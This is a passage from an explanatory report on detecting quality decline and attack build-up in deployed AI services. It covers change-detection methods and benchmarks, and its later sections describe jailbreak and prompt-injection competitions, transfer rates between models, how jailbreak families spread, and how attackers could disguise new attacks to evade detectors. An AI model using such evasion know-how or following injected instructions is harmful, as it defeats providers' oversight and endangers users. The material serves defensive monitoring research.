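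Comparing platforms would have helped locate the fault. Amazon and Google also serve Claude, and at its peak the routing error affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The misconfiguration and the compiler fault affected neither platform. If the same questions had produced worse answers only through Anthropic's own service, the model and the questions would have been very unlikely causes.

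### Similar complaints, different causes

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used less reasoning by default, because longer reasoning had caused delays.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
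- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told the model to keep its text short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reported that internal tests missed them, partly because staff used different versions of the product from customers. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her findings, but her method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and any operator who keeps logs could use it.

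When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, it found several small problems rather than a single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug in how the model chose tokens affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also relying more on compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Each compaction in a session lowered quality, so average quality could fall as users relied on it more, even without any update.

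A token bug sometimes made Codex switch to another language, such as Korean, mid-sentence. A few weeks earlier, Claude had been inserting Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. The companies traced these problems to unrelated faults in their own software, although the similar complaints might have suggested a shared cause.

### Repeating the same questions

The most direct test of quality is to ask a deployed system the same questions every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) does this with about 100 short tests, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a word. It tests 16 models from seven providers, many of them daily, for about $50 a run. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly.

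Reusing the same questions each day removes the noise that comes from some batches being harder than others. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 20, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 70, and the daily standard error is √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 points. If the tester drew 100 fresh questions of the same kind each day, the standard error would be about 4.6 points.

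From 17 to 31 August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found daily fluctuations in scores but no consistent rise or fall for any model. They take changes in the ranking as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, but noise could explain these changes equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, and a difference that small would often reverse by chance. An earlier trial run, from 20 to 28 July, is more suggestive of a real change. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores seemed to worsen within days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model.

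In the same fortnight in August, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had all become wordier and less reliable. These complaints don't necessarily conflict with the test results. GardenBench requires answers in a fixed format, so it can't measure wordiness, and it tested several of the leading models only weekly or every two weeks. The complaints are also weak evidence that quality fell, because they come from a website that collects complaints about AI.

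### Adding up small shortfalls

A small decline can remain within the daily noise for weeks. The CUSUM rule, which comes from industrial quality control, keeps a running sum of shortfalls and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + baseline − today's score − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and a common choice is half the decline that the observer wants to detect. Suppose that a system has a baseline of 80 and a standard error of 2 points, and that the observer sets k at 1 and the threshold at 10:

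| Day | Score | Shortfall minus k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 77 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 78 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 76 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 77 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 76 | 3 | 11 (alarm) |

No score was more than two standard errors below the baseline, but the run of low scores was enough to trigger an alarm. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings detect a lasting 2-point decline after about ten days on average. They also produce a false alarm about once every two and a half years for one system, or about once every three months across ten systems.

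### Detecting any change at all

Running a benchmark every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a much cheaper test, log-probability tracking, which detects whether a model has changed without measuring how good it is. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The test has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" repeatedly, ask for one token of output, and record the reported log-probabilities.
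2. Do the same later, and average each token's log-probability separately for the earlier and later samples.
3. Calculate the test statistic, S, which is the average over all tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|.
4. Mix the two sets of samples, split them at random many times and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

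If the probabilities of two tokens went from 60% and 30% to 50% and 40%, for example, their logarithms would change by 0.18 and 0.29, and S would be about 0.24. The random splits are necessary because log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, depending on the hardware and the other requests the server is processing.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The costs below are for checking one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices:

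| Method | Chance of ranking an altered model above an unaltered one | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 92% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| Comparing samples of longer answers | 67% | $146 |

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. An endpoint counted as changed only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those contacted declined to give details and two didn't reply.

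Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, for which the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting (temperature) at zero, most inputs produce the same first token every time, but a border input may produce either of the two. Even a slight change to the model tends to make it produce the same one every time.

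Border inputs are easy to find by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found them on up to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Their method then monitors five such inputs per endpoint, sampling each three times. If the tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three matching samples for any one input a quarter of the time, but for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year.

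In 23 days of daily monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

### A change need not be a decline

A change in a model may be an improvement, or a move to new hardware that doesn't affect users. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that the tokens on one endpoint had changed while their probabilities had not, which probably meant a superficial change in how the system splits text. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 points on average, and just under half of the changes were declines. Replacing a generation is a much larger step than a silent update, but the result suggests that the direction of a change is hard to guess.

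An observer can combine the methods by checking for changes every hour and running a quality test after an alarm. The observer also needs recent scores from before the alarm, since the old version may no longer be available to test.

Change detectors also miss some declines. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would have been misrouted about once every five days, too rarely to shift an average. The Claude Code problems of 2026 were in the product and did not affect the API, so monitoring the API would not have detected them. Detectors also miss declines caused by input drift, because the systems themselves do not change.

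### Did they change together?

To test for synchrony, an observer counts how many systems changed in the same window and compares that number with what their separate rates of change would produce. In the log-probability study, endpoints changed 0.86 times a year on average, which gives each a 1.6% chance of changing in a given week. For ten endpoints that change independently at this rate:

- two or more will change in the same week about once every 21 months
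- three or more will do so about once every 40 years

Three changes in one week would therefore deserve an investigation, but the threshold depends on the provider and the number of systems. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and none at OpenAI. Ten endpoints changing at the Fireworks rate would produce a week with two or more changes about three times a year. All 189 endpoints together would average about three changes a week.

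Companies also tend to release updates on working days. To allow for this, the observer can shift each system's whole list of change dates by a random number of weeks, count the overlaps again, and repeat this many times. The shifts preserve each system's rate of change and preferred weekdays, so the new counts show how much overlap to expect without a common cause.

Even when several systems do change at the same time, the reason may be harmless. In January 2026, two hosting companies appeared to change the same DeepSeek model. Together AI had also just redirected requests for that model to a newer version, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues suggest that several hosts may have made the same swap. An observer should therefore also test whether the systems got worse at the same time.

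### When the questions cause the decline

Averaging the scores of several systems can reveal a common decline too small to detect in any one of them. This works only if their scoring errors are mostly independent, because averaging does not reduce shared errors.

Suppose an observer scores ten systems daily, each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.6 points. But if all ten systems get the same new questions each day, a hard batch lowers every score at once. If the correlation between the errors is 0.4, the standard error of the average rises to √(0.6 × 4/10 + 0.4 × 4), or about 1.4 points.

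Suppose an alarm sounds when the average is 2 points below its baseline. If the systems' errors were independent, chance alone would set it off about once in three and a half years. With correlated errors, chance would set it off about every two weeks, and each false alarm would look as if all ten systems were getting worse together. Adding more systems with the same correlation could reduce the standard error only to about 1.3 points.

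One remedy is to give the same questions to control systems that can't have changed, such as open models that the observer runs on separate, unchanged hardware. If the controls' scores fall too, the cause is probably the questions or the grading. A single control isn't enough, because its own noise raises the standard error of the comparison to 1.6 points. Ten controls reduce it to 0.7 points, if hard questions affect them as much as they affect the monitored systems.

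Another remedy is to reuse the same questions, but then the observer can't detect input drift, and providers may eventually train their models on the questions. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep theirs secret for this reason. It makes sense to use both kinds of question, because the combination also helps to find the cause:

| What happened | Fixed questions | Fresh questions like those users ask | Controls on the fresh questions |
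|---|---|---|---|
| The models or their serving software got worse | Scores fall | Scores fall | No change |
| Users' inputs drifted | No change | Scores fall | Scores probably fall |
| One batch of questions was hard | No change | Scores fall briefly | Scores fall briefly |

Even when a benchmark's questions stay fixed, some measurement errors can affect several models at once. GardenBench marks an answer wrong if it takes more than five minutes, and it accesses three of its models through the same service, Fireworks. If Fireworks slowed down, all three scores could fall although the models' answers were no worse.

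### Signals from long conversations

All these methods either need questions with known answers or detect changes without showing whether they are for the worse. Operators would prefer a signal that comes from ordinary use and changes before accuracy falls. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) looked for one in 100-turn conversations where a model had to track something that kept changing, such as the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact answer, so Şenol knew when the model was wrong.

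Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. When the model was given a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, accuracy averaged 65% to 71% from turn 21 on.

Şenol set a false-alarm limit of 5% on conversations in which the difficulty of the questions stayed the same. A signal counted as an early warning only if it respected that limit, raised an alarm before a monitor of accuracy did, and did both across models. No candidate passed. Some did not even move in the expected direction, as these averages for GPT-4o-mini show:

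| Measure (from 0 to 1) | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: repeated answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: reasoning steps don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability: repeated replies use similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A model that has settled on a wrong stock count can reason from it smoothly and repeat it every time. An operator who monitored stability would have seen it improve slightly while nearly all the answers became wrong.

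The collapse also began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. Şenol therefore ran another test on the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy fell only when the questions became harder. A CUSUM on accuracy itself caught 6 of 18 declines in one model and 1 of 18 in another. A later version with a fixed baseline caught 14 and 15, respectively, but in the first model it raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations without a decline. The same rule applied to coherence caught only 5 and 8, usually later than the accuracy monitor did.

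Detection is difficult partly because a single conversation contains little data. In simulations, Şenol's detectors reliably caught only drops of about 50 percentage points or more in one conversation. Pooling six conversations lowered that threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. The simulated conversations were independent, so pooling would help less if many users ran into the same hard topic at once.

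The models in this study are small or old by current standards, and Şenol did not test every signal. Measures of the model's own uncertainty, for example, might work better. The study also looks at failures within a conversation rather than across companies. But products that keep the whole conversation as their only record could share this weakness, and fluent, consistent answers would be poor evidence that they were working.

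### Precursor or failure?

Whether degradation is a precursor depends on the failure being predicted. Suppose a hospital's software writes 1,000 notes a day and staff can find and correct up to 50 bad ones. Failure is defined in advance as bad notes reaching patients' records uncorrected, which happens when more than 5% are bad. If the share of bad notes rises from 2% by one percentage point a month, an alarm at 3% gives two months of lead time. If a faulty update raises the share from 2% to 6% overnight, there is no lead time. If nobody checks the notes, the first bad one counts as a failure.

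Gradual causes, such as input drift or the growing use of compaction, leave the most time for a warning, but most of the faults in the post-mortems began suddenly, with an update. None of the three accounts describes a loss of quality that led to an outage. The failure that users complained about was the worse answers themselves.

Anthropic's routing error is a partial exception, because it was small for 24 days before it became large. Someone who had found it in early August could have prevented the surge. But they couldn't have predicted the surge's timing from the error's early size, because the timing depended on an unrelated change in traffic. During those 24 days, the error was a vulnerability that was already causing failures in the 0.8% of requests it affected.

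## Can changes in hostile inputs give advance notice?

Hostile inputs include jailbreaks, which users type in, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to read. A faulty update can cause failures without warning, but an attack usually takes preparation, which may leave traces. Somebody has to find an input that works, and others have to copy it before it can do wide harm.

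### Why one attack can reach many models

An attack developed on one model transfers if it also works on another. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues generated jailbreaks on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models. The jailbreaks worked more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

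Attacks still transferred between the much stronger models of 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition with 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and the organisers concluded that different AI systems risk correlated failures.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured transfer in more detail. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with prompt injections, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, and it depended heavily on which model the attack had first beaten:

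| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

*It's a TRAP!* (2025) found the same asymmetry in web agents. Injections that had hijacked GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had hijacked DeepSeek-R1. One successful injection against a robust model is therefore more worrying than many against a weak one.

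These figures probably overstate how well the attacks themselves transfer. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those scenarios may have been easy to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next.

Attacks built on small models can fail completely to transfer to large ones. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attack images built on a small Qwen model. With the images, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose from 24% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%.

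Jailbreaks may transfer between models because the models process text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared all pairs among 20 open models and found that jailbreaks always transferred well between models with similar internal activity. They also transferred between some dissimilar pairs, so a low similarity score does not guarantee safety. Because the score measures a standing vulnerability, a warning has to come from what attackers do.

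### What an observer might see first

Four changes could appear before an attack does wide harm, and each has innocent explanations:

| Change | Who could see it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts to break a model | The model's provider | A competition or a news story |
| A new family of similar inputs | The provider, or anyone who searches forums and websites | One enthusiast, or teaching material |
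| The same family at several providers | Only someone with data from all of them | A published research paper |
| A rising success rate | A provider that checks its models' answers | A model update that weakened the safeguards |

Dziemian and colleagues grouped the competition's successful attacks into families with nearly identical text. The largest family contained 63 attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant submitted all 63, so the number of people using a family may be a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

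Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate on most models, but on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 the rate rose sharply when participants discovered reusable templates. A provider tracking the rate would have noticed the rise only after a template had started to work. That is too late to prevent the first failures, but it might be early enough to protect other products.

A rise in hostile inputs is stronger evidence when separate observers record it than when only one does. When attackers began to exploit React2Shell, a software vulnerability, security researchers' two groups of sensors both recorded the attack on 5 December. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) treats this as a sign of a broad campaign rather than a quirk of one sensor. Two AI providers could make the same comparison, but a match would not show whether attackers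 had spread the input or had all read the same post.

### Measuring a shift

To compare this month's hostile inputs with last month's, analysts usually convert each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. They can then use a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same mixture. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

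MMD² = (average similarity within last month) + (average similarity within this month) − 2 × (average similarity between the months)

Suppose that two inputs have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. Last month, half the inputs came from family A and half from family B. This month, 40% come from A, 40% from B and 20% from a new family, C. The average similarity is 0.5 within last month's inputs, 0.36 within this month's and 0.4 between the two months, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.06. The analyst can compare this value with the values from random splits, as in log-probability tracking.

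Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which of two months an input came from, then test it on inputs it has not seen. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. If it does better, the analyst can look at the inputs it classified correctly with the most confidence to see what is new.

A third approach is to count new clusters, meaning groups of inputs that resemble one another but no known family. This works best when a new family is still rare. Suppose a provider catches 10,000 hostile inputs every week. One new family starts with 10 inputs and doubles weekly, while the others shrink to make room, so the total volume never changes. The new family succeeds 30% of the time and the others 1%:

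| Week | Inputs from the new family | Share of the total | Best possible accuracy of the classifier | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 103 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.2% | 50.1% | 106 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.8% | 50.4% | 123 |
| 6 | 320 | 3.2% | 51.6% | 193 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 12.8% | 56.4% | 471 |

An alarm based on volume would never sound. If the provider had defined wide harm in advance as 400 successful attacks a week, the onset would be in week 8, and the other alarms would have these lead times:

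- An alarm for any new cluster of 20 inputs would sound in week 2, six weeks ahead.
- An alarm for successful attacks two standard deviations above their usual 100 or so would sound in week 4, four weeks ahead.
- The classifier would stand out in week 6, two weeks ahead, if the provider tested it on 5,000 inputs from each period. Guessing would then give an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 0.5 points.

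The cluster alarm gives the earliest warning, but it would also go off for every new family of hostile inputs that never spreads. Counting successful attacks avoids these false alarms, but the provider has to recognise harmful answers after the system has given them. Software will miss some, because software that could catch them all would already have blocked them.

Two-sample tests also react to ordinary changes in what users ask, so it helps to run them only on inputs that already look hostile. Even then, a test may sound when attackers merely switch from one familiar attack to another. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed a test that ignores such switches:

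1. For each new input, calculate a p-value against every known attack method. This is roughly the share of that method's past inputs that were at least as unusual as the new one.
2. Take −log(p), which averages about 1 for inputs from that method and is 3 when p is 0.05.
3. Average this number over the last ten inputs, separately for each method.
4. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known method that fits best.
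5. Sound an alarm if even this lowest average stays above a threshold three times in a row.

Qian and colleagues tried the test on 11 attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. It detected 46% of switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 sequences that used a single known method. Methods that closely resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, with a correlation of 0.98 between a method's detection rate and its distance from the nearest known method.

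These are good results for a rare kind of alarm, but the conditions were favourable. Every input in the sequences was an attack, and once a new method appeared, all the inputs that followed used it. In real traffic, attacks are scattered among harmless requests and several methods overlap. The models were also small and old by current standards.

### How quickly jailbreaks spread

The best evidence on timing comes from the first year of ChatGPT. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in public datasets. It grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families.

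Jailbreak families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Someone who read the right forums could have known about many jailbreaks weeks before they became easy to find. But the 23 days are the time between two public appearances, and the study did not measure how long a jailbreak took to do harm, or whether it ever did.

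About ten in eleven families never grew to nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two places over 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven places over 208 days. An alarm for every new family would have been false about ten times out of eleven, even if we count every larger family as a success. An alarm raised only after a family had appeared in, say, three places would have been more selective but later.

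The data also include an early case of one person carrying attacks between providers. The most prolific Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used jailbreaks from the same period to test how quickly a detector becomes outdated. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% within nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own decisions, without new human labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's attacks.

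The slow change in jailbreaks is encouraging for early warning, but much of it was simulated. Privacy rules kept Piet and colleagues from using providers' traffic, so they drew around 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks as daily samples based on votes on a jailbreak website. They also left out attacks written by software, which can change much faster than attacks written by hand. AI systems have become far better at writing such attacks since 2023.

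### Searching the web for prompt injections

Prompt injections on public websites are easier for outsiders to study. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google reported that malicious injections in a large public archive of web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and Google found no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025. The archive leaves out most social media. The increase could also reflect publicity as well as preparation for attacks.

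Google's searches also showed that publicity about attacks can easily be mistaken for attacks, since most of the initial matches were harmless text such as research papers and security articles. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for known phrases, and 15,387 of the 31,206 matches were real injections. Many of the real injections came from website owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content, so a rise in injections does not necessarily mean a rise in attackers.

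Because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, a new template that began to spread should be easy to recognise. Counting hosts (roughly, websites) measures that spread better than counting pages. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts, so a count of pages would miss that the second had spread much further. Widespread copying is weak evidence that an attack works, because Khodayari and colleagues found that injections worked at most 8% of the time in their tests, and that rate was for small models reading plain text.

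### Scanning before software attacks

Software security has a longer record of this kind of warning. Before breaking into networks, attackers often scan the internet for machines that run a particular product. In *Early Warning Signals* (2025), GreyNoise, a company that records such activity and sells the data, examined 216 spikes in scanning and attempted break-ins. In 80% of cases, someone disclosed a new vulnerability in the same technology within six weeks. GreyNoise looked more widely but saw the pattern only in certain products from eight vendors.

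A second study followed 18 vendors for 103 days in late 2025 and early 2026. A disclosure followed nearly two-thirds of the spikes within six weeks and about half within three, Cybersecurity Dive reported. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* gives the median lead time as 11 days. The number of connections predicted disclosures, but the number of addresses they came from did not. In one case, spikes aimed at Cisco products began 39 days before the company disclosed a critical flaw.

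These percentages need a baseline, because the vendors disclose vulnerabilities often. GreyNoise links its spikes to 33 vulnerabilities. If 33 disclosures fell at random across 18 vendors and 103 days, a vendor would have at least one in 53% of six-week periods and 31% of three-week periods. The six-week result (nearly two-thirds) is not much better than chance, while the three-week result (about half) is further above chance. The true baseline could be higher, since the 33 may leave out disclosures that no spike preceded, or lower, since a vendor may disclose several flaws at once.

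Attacks often surge after a vulnerability is disclosed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. An alarm based on volume could easily have missed the earlier attacks and sounded only after the disclosure. Similarly, *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) found that scanning for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software, began on the day of its disclosure in December 2021 or the evening before, and peaked about a week later. Some of the early scans came from harmless sources.

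The comparison with AI is useful but incomplete, because attacks on AI models may have no equivalent of scanning, the stage that gave the longest warning. In GreyNoise's second study, scanning gave an average of 12.1 days' warning, compared with 9 days for attempts to run code remotely and 7.8 days for password guessing, according to SC Media. Attackers scan because they don't know which machines are vulnerable, but anyone who wants to attack a major AI model already knows where to find it. Repeated attempts to break one model are more like the later stages, which give less notice.

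AI providers can respond faster than software companies because they can change a model or filter for all their customers at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install a fix. Trout and colleagues consider fast patching an underappreciated protection. They also note that universal jailbreaks and self-spreading injections have so far appeared only as demonstrations, without a major loss. Without such a loss to study, nobody can yet check whether a change in hostile inputs precedes a systemic failure.

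### What monitors miss

A provider mostly counts the attacks it already knows how to catch, so a dangerous change can look like an improvement. Suppose that 1,000 attacks a day all come from an old family, and the filter catches 95% of them. If half the attacks then switch to a new family, of which the filter catches 10%, the number caught falls from 950 to 525 although the number of attempts has not changed. An unexplained fall in the number caught may therefore deserve as much attention as a rise.

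Attackers also change their behavior to avoid detection. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their jailbreaks publicly, and that family of jailbreaks took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The average delay of 23 days would have been a poor guide to the group trying hardest to hide. The main places for sharing jailbreaks also changed. Reddit and Discord accounted for most jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September more than 75% appeared on websites, so an observer who read only forums would have seen a misleading decline.

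Publishing how an alarm works makes it easier to evade. Qian and colleagues' test is weakest against attacks that resemble known ones, so an attacker who knew this could disguise a new attack as an old one. The disguise might make the attack easier for an ordinary filter to catch, but nobody has measured that trade-off. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to their detector.

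Researchers' tests can also trigger false alarms. Dziemian and colleagues' competition produced 272,000 attempts within three weeks, which could look like a coordinated campaign to a provider that did not know about it. Providers can exclude registered tests from their counts, but they cannot exclude attempts by the many people who try a jailbreak because they have read about it.

Attackers can also practise unseen on open models run on their own computers. If their attacks transferred reliably to commercial models, providers might see no probing before the real attack. The transfer figures suggest that attacks do not transfer easily to the most robust models, since those that had beaten Qwen3 VL did not work on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers probably have to practise on such a model directly, where its provider can see them. That provider still may not know whether the same attack has reached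 its competitors, because companies rarely pool such data. Even after the competition, each company received only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while government institutes in the UK and the US received the full set.

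## Do systems recover more slowly before they fail?

Every service suffers small disturbances, such as a burst of traffic or a server restart, and normally recovers. If each recovery takes longer than the last, whatever keeps the service stable may be weakening. This effect, called critical slowing down, could warn of a tipping point, but it wouldn't show what is wrong. Some theories also predict that the affected parts will become more correlated.

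### Why recovery slows

The simplest model has one quantity, x, which is the distance from normal, such as the number of waiting requests above the usual queue:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If φ is 0.5, a disturbance of 100 shrinks to 50 and then 25. If φ is 0.9, it shrinks only to 90 and then 81, so new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, and they add up. Three formulas follow from the model:

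- recovery time (until 37% of a disturbance remains) = −1/ln φ
- variance of x = (variance of the noise) / (1 − φ²)
- lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between x and its previous value) = φ

| φ | Recovery time in steps | Variance of x, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 50.3 |

Observers can rarely watch one disturbance fade on its own, so they usually track the autocorrelation and the variance.

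A standard equation shows why φ rises near a tipping point:

dx/dt = r − x²

While r is positive, x settles at √r, and a small disturbance fades with a recovery time of 1/(2√r). If conditions slowly push r from 1 down to 0.01, the system gradually loses stability and its recovery time grows from 0.5 to 5. If x is measured once per unit of time, φ rises from 0.14 to 0.82. When r falls below zero, the resting point disappears and x suddenly collapses, falling without limit.

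Variance is the less reliable of the two signs. If φ stays at 0.5 and the variance of the noise quadruples, the variance of x rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original noise variance, which is almost the same increase as if φ had risen to 0.9. Stronger noise doesn't affect the autocorrelation, but if surges in traffic start to last hours instead of minutes, the autocorrelation of the queue will rise even if the service is as stable as before.

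### Drones with damaged propellers

The best evidence from engineering comes from *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), in which van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues cut pieces off the propellers of small four-rotor drones. Their autonomous drone always lost control at about 30% damage to one propeller, and sometimes at 15% in demanding conditions. They recorded 247 flights of about a minute each with 0%, 10% or 15% damage, some in wind from a large fan. They then removed slow trends from each rotor's speed measurements and calculated the autocorrelation over 0.6-second windows.

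The drone's autocorrelation rose with damage. A reading from a flight with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, and a reading with 15% damage was higher 76% of the time; 50% would mean no difference. At 10% damage, the drone still followed its path almost as well as an undamaged one because its controller compensated. A second drone, with a human pilot and more tolerant software, could hover with up to 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage over 120 flights.

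AI services resemble drones more than lakes or forests, because they produce measurements every second and automatic controls such as load balancing can hide a growing weakness from users, as the drone's controller did. However, van Beers and colleagues compared levels of damage and did not forecast individual crashes, and none of the 247 flights ended in one. A single reading is also a poor guide at 10% damage, because it would be lower than a healthy reading 41% of the time. The indicator doesn't show how far away the threshold is, and it needs a baseline measured on the same machine when healthy. An AI provider that changes its models and software every few weeks would have to keep measuring a new baseline.

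### Missed collapses and false alarms

Many early studies of slowing down looked only at systems known to have collapsed, so they could not measure false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured them using three records: a simulated population under growing pressure, an experiment with water fleas, and climate data from Antarctic ice. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model, so they knew which ones were heading for collapse.

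They tested the usual indicator, a rising trend in variance, against a method that compares how well the two models fit the data:

| Record | Data points | Collapses caught at a 5% false-alarm rate: variance | Same: model comparison | False-alarm rate when catching 90%: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
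| Antarctic ice | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice, the variance trend did about as well as chance. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case, because the artificial collapses all followed the theory. The perfect score for model comparison on the ice data is also optimistic, because the method tested for exactly the kind of collapse that had generated the records.

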